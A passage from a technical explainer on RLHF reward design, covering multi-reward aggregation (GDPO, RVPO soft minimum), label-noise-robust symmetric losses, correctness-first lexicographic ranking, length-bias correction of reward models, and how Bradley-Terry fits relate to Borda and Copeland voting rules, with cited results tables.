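$$A_{\text{main}}\left[1-\tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{main}}|}\right)\right].$$

Because tanh stays below 1 for any finite input, the bracket is always positive and the sign cannot change. With a main advantage of 0.2, an auxiliary advantage of −1.4 and α = 0.5, simple addition gives −0.5, while this rule gives almost zero. Training then subtracts the group mean again, which can still change some signs, but responses with a positive main advantage stay ahead of those with a negative one.

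Another approach gives the second reward only if the response achieves the main goal. *GDPO* found that this enforced priorities better than giving the main reward a larger weight, particularly when the second goal was much easier than the main one.

Some developers have several goals and want acceptable performance on all of them. GDPO standardises each reward within the group and then averages the results, so a high score on one goal can hide a failure on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, call this constraint neglect. They replace the average with a "soft minimum" over the $M$ standardised rewards $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$:

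$$A=-\frac1k\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-kZ_j}\right).$$

As $k$ approaches zero, the soft minimum becomes the ordinary average of the rewards, and as $k$ grows, it approaches the lowest reward. When the rewards differ by much less than $1/k$, it is roughly the average minus $k/2$ times the variance of the rewards across goals. Suppose one response has standardised rewards of 2 and −1 on two goals, and another has 0.4 on both. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so the lopsided response ranks first. With $k=1$, the soft minimum is −0.36 for the lopsided response and still 0.4 for the balanced one, so the ranking reverses.

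The soft minimum reverses part of the order that averaging produces, as does summing log-sigmoid rewards. The separate rewards disagree about which response is better, so neither order is the original one. If one response is at least as good as another on every goal and better on one, both the average and the soft minimum rank it higher.

Montero and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with an AI judge checking each answer against 5 to 17 criteria. They trained each model size five times and evaluated the models on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. The table gives average scores for the 14-billion-parameter model.

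| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with one overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Lowest reward only | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO mainly helps by reducing the model's deterioration late in training. Its lead at the best checkpoint is small compared with the variation between runs, except over GDPO. The results are also sensitive to $k$, which the researchers chose using the same benchmark. In one exploratory run with the 7-billion-parameter model, starting $k$ at 1 instead of 0.5 reduced the final score from 0.204 to zero.

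RVPO also gives more weight to whichever criterion has the lowest score, even if the judge is wrong about it. With 50% label noise on one criterion, RVPO gave that criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, while using only the lowest reward gave it 2.10 times.

Combining rewards can even reverse the effect of one of them. When two rewards largely measure the same thing, an engineer may remove the correlation between them before adding them, to avoid counting it twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that if the two rewards are nearly identical but have different weights, this step effectively makes the smaller weight negative. If one weight is twice the other, the standard symmetric form of the step does this when the correlation exceeds 0.8. Training then lowers a response's advantage for scoring well on a reward the engineer meant to encourage.

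## When the original ranking is wrong

The case for preserving order assumes that the original reward ranks responses correctly. If it does not, an order-preserving transformation keeps the errors too.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 to its score for every token. In the running example, B has a true reward of 0.6 and 100 tokens, and C has a true reward of 0.5 and 200 tokens. The reward model scores them 0.8 and 0.9, so the worse response ranks first. Every strictly increasing function $f$ gives $f(0.9)>f(0.8)$, so C still ranks first after the transformation. A function that never decreases but is flat in places can at best tie the two.

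If B and C were the only possible responses, training on any of these strictly increasing functions would make the ideal policy worse than the reference policy. The covariance sum that proves improvement under a correct ranking would have just one term, and that term would be negative. A stronger KL penalty would reduce the damage, but the ideal policy would still be worse than the reference policy.

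To put B first, the adjustment has to use something other than the score. Subtracting 0.002 per token gives B 0.6 and C 0.5, which is the right order. The same kind of penalty put A below B when the original rewards were right, so it repairs a ranking only when the reward model has the bias.

Many reward models favor longer answers and jargon more than people do. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models preferred the longer of two answers 60.1% of the time, while people did so 33.7% of the time. Reward models preferred the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Further training on examples that counter these biases lowered the models' preference for longer answers to 45.2%, still well above the 33.7% for people.

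### Random label errors

Ranking errors can also come from annotators who pick the wrong response. Nishimori and colleagues model these mistakes as random flips of the label. Let $p$ be the probability that an error-free label favours response $a$ over $b$, and ε the flip rate. The recorded label then favours $a$ with probability

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

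If ε is below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so the majority stays on the same side but shrinks. When 40% of the comparisons are flipped, a 70% majority becomes 54%, and detecting it with the same confidence takes about 30 times as many comparisons.

The choice of loss function affects how well a reward model copes with this. A loss ℓ is symmetric if $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every $z$. If $z$ is the true winner's lead in score, the expected loss under random flips is

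$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K.$$

Flipped labels therefore only scale the loss down and add a constant, so the same rewards still minimise it. The logistic loss lacks this property. If the true winner's reward is higher by 5, the logistic loss on a flipped label is 5.01, and it keeps growing with the lead. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^z)$, is symmetric. Its value on the same label is 0.99, and it never exceeds 1.

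However, symmetric losses do not preserve the margins. Without flips, the expected loss for a pair is $(2p-1)\,\ell(z)+(1-p)K$, so whenever $p > 1/2$, any lead that minimizes $\ell(z)$ is optimal. The ramp loss, another symmetric loss, reaches zero at a lead of 1. Any lead of at least 1 is therefore equally good, whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer the winner.

Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each digit's value was its true reward. The researchers generated labels with the Bradley-Terry model, then flipped some of them. The table shows how often the trained model gave the larger digit the higher score, averaged over five runs.

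| Loss | Symmetric | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | No | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | No | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | Yes | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | Yes | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The ramp and sigmoid losses did best even without added flips, perhaps because Bradley-Terry labels already contain errors. When two digits differ by 1, the smaller one wins 27% of the time. The logistic loss would also rank the digits correctly if it had unlimited and evenly spread comparisons, so its poor results come from how it handles limited data.

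They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, replacing DPO's logistic loss with the same losses. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was more helpful than a reference answer. They compared the results with those of rDPO, which corrects DPO's loss using the flip rate the researchers gave it, and ROPO, which mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses.

| Loss | Anthropic data, no added flips | Anthropic data, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
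|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The differences are smaller here. With 40% flips, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on one dataset and 5.2 on the other, but more than half of each lead was present without added flips. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied only the generated answers, so they do not measure how much results differ between training runs.

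The noise model assumes that every pair has the same chance of a flip. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are similar. These extra mistakes alone do not change which response most labels favour, as long as each pair's flip rate stays below one half. The problem is serious when most labels for a pair are wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. The label is then wrong whenever the older model gave the better answer, and no loss function can recover the right order from such labels alone. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference, and these also bias the direction in which DPO moves the model.

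Random labels don't necessarily produce random rankings. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on pure noise still tended to order answers by length. It also reports that corrupting 30% of the labels changed a reward model's preference in 20.4% of pairs.

### Putting correctness first

When a program can check answers, an engineer can use the results to override the reward model's ranking. *From Absolute to Relative* does this with a lexicographic ranking, in which a later criterion counts only when the earlier ones tie.

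1. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and a reward model ranks the answers.
2. Every correct answer goes above every wrong one.
3. Correct answers go into length bands of 2,048 tokens, with shorter bands first.
4. The reward model's order decides between correct answers in the same band, and between wrong answers.

A correct answer of 2,000 tokens always ranks above a correct one of 2,100 tokens because a boundary lies between them. No boundary separates correct answers of 100 and 2,000 tokens, so the reward model's scores determine their order. The rank-based correction to each pass/fail score is at most 0.1. To avoid discouraging correct answers that rank low, the method keeps their advantages at or above −0.001. It also caps the advantages of wrong answers at 0.001.

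The researchers trained two reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics and logic problems.

| Model and method | Mathematics | Logic | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 52.3% | 7.4% | 10,050 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 53.4% | 12.5% | 6,943 |
| 1.5B, lexicographic ranking | 55.4% | 24.8% | 6,484 |
| 8B, before training | 61.6% | 32.4% | 7,871 |
| 8B, GRPO | 62.9% | 54.3% | 6,567 |
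| 8B, lexicographic ranking | 65.9% | 64.8% | 5,025 |

Besides re-ranking answers, the method differs from GRPO by also learning from groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. In a separate test with the smaller model, the researchers removed one criterion at a time. Average accuracy fell from 47.1% to 45.7% without the correctness step, but rose slightly to 47.2% without the length step, which also made answers 5% longer when removed. The researchers included length partly to offset reward models' preference for long answers, but in this test it shortened answers without making them more accurate.

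### Removing length bias from scores

Most open-ended tasks have no checker, but an engineer can estimate how much of a score comes from length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats the score as the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length. It assumes that true quality is unrelated to length on average. It estimates the average score at each length with a regression that gives the most weight to responses of similar length, and subtracts that average from the original score. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

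Combining the regression with a small length penalty raised the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average. The regression alone did almost as well. A few models' scores fell, by about a point at most.

Huang and colleagues also found that the correction reversed more pairs when a model's scores depended more strongly on length, in either direction. A 3-point gain in accuracy means that at least about 3% of pairs went from wrong to right, and the total number of reversals is higher if other pairs went from right to wrong. The benchmark favours such a correction because the shorter answer is the right choice in 60% of pairs. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias, which makes the scores favour short answers.

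The corrected scores also produced better training data. Huang and colleagues used them to choose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, then trained models on these pairs with DPO. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval2 rose from about 41% to 51% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 63% to 70% for Gemma-2-9B, and answers became 15% to 24% shorter. A fixed length penalty achieved most of this gain, but its effect depends on the scale of each reward model's scores.

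*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the correction on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval responses, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four state-of-the-art reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original. Using the corrected scores to select the best of several answers lowered the AlpacaEval win rate in two cases and raised it in two others. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 3.6 points in one case.

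For example, suppose a simple question has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that both score 1, and an essay prompt has answers of 500 and 600 tokens that both score 5. Within each prompt, the scores don't depend on length. Yet a straight line fitted to all four scores rises by 0.94 per 100 tokens, and subtracting it from the scores puts the longer answer 0.94 below the shorter one on both prompts. The slope comes from the difference between the prompts rather than from a length bias. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so an engineer should estimate the bias within prompts.

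Even a well-estimated correction for length can remove useful information, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that a length penalty and the regression method both improved accuracy on pairs where the more stylish answer was worse, but reduced accuracy on pairs where the more stylish answer was better.

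Other methods edit the reward model. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. It finds the direction in that representation that varies with a feature such as length or confidence, and makes the score less sensitive to that direction. On a test where people preferred the answer with the less appealing style, average accuracy across five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, so at least 18% of the pairs changed order. For one model, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. Two language models trained using GRPO, with the edited version of that model as the reward, gave less wordy answers. Judged quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 for one and stayed the same for the other.

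*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) removed the length bias from a critic's score and used the result as the reward. The fully corrected version scored 29.2% on the 2026 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 21.2% before training and 25.0% for PPO trained with every correctness label.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to GRPO training, the average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model became more confident, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect such a shift, even if the tester knows the true rewards, because the trained policy produces different responses. They recommend measuring quality and several possible biases on responses from the trained policy or from best-of-n selection.

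### When people disagree

A reward model can also contradict the majority when every annotator reports their preferences accurately. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red | Green | Blue |
| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |

Blue beats both red and green by 3 votes to 2, and red beats green by 5 to 0, so the majority order is blue, red, green. An aggregation rule has pairwise majority consistency if it always returns the majority order when one exists.

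The standard Bradley-Terry fit does not have this property. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for each option $i$,

$$\sum_{k\ne i}\sigma(r_i-r_k)=\sum_{k\ne i}P(i\text{ beats }k).$$

The left side is larger for options with higher scores, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the right side. The right side is the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each option's share of the votes against every other option. Red gets 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, blue gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and green gets 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. If green's score is set to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although 60% prefer blue.

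This example shows a limit of the earlier guarantee that a classification-calibrated loss recovers the right order. Nishimori and colleagues prove it by treating each pair separately, but the pairs are linked because each option has a single score. The guarantee holds for the logistic loss if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the preferences in this example do not. The ramp loss would recover the majority order here, because scores of 2, 1 and 0 for blue, red and green give every pair its lowest possible loss.

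Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the standard fit does agree with majority preferences when exactly one annotator judges each pair. Every winning share is then 0 or 1, so an option's Borda count is its number of wins. If the labels also fit a single ranking, the best option beats all the others, the next best beats all but one, and so on, so the reward model recovers that ranking. They argue that this explains much of the practical success of reward models, because developers rarely pay for more than one judgement per pair.

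However, each pair's "majority" is then a single person. If a randomly chosen voter judges each pair of colours, the three labels match the true majority order only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). A reward model also generalises across similar prompts, so single labels on many similar pairs can together produce the same 60–40 split and bring back the Borda order.

When several annotators judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the majority vote first and fitting the reward model to the result:

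$$\min_r\;-\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbf 1\big[P(i\text{ beats }j)>\tfrac12\big]\,\log\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The scores then rank the responses by their number of majority wins, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Blue has two wins, red one and green none. This change provably ensures pairwise majority consistency when every annotator ranks all the responses. The proof assumes that each response can have any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that if the reward must instead be a linear function of fixed features, the standard fit can violate pairwise majorities even with equal numbers of comparisons.

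The majority order is not necessarily better than the Borda order. Taking the majority vote first treats a 51% preference like a unanimous one. In the example, nobody ranks red last, but two of the five voters rank blue last. A developer who wants to avoid answers that many people dislike may reasonably prefer the Borda order.

### When to change an order

An engineer should keep the original order of two responses unless other information about them is more reliable than their scores. A correctness check is usually more reliable, and so are repeated votes when single labels are noisy. An estimate of length bias justifies changing the order only if the bias holds among responses to the same prompt and the longer responses are not better.

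An engineer can test whether a change meets this standard by checking a sample of the pairs it reverses. If a correction reverses a share $s$ of all pairs, and a fraction $w$ of those were originally wrong, accuracy changes by $s(2w-1)$. Reversing 10% of pairs, of which 65% were wrong, raises accuracy by 3 points. If fewer than half were wrong, accuracy falls. When the evidence for either order is about equal, the engineer can give the two responses equal rewards so that training does not favour one based on a guess.
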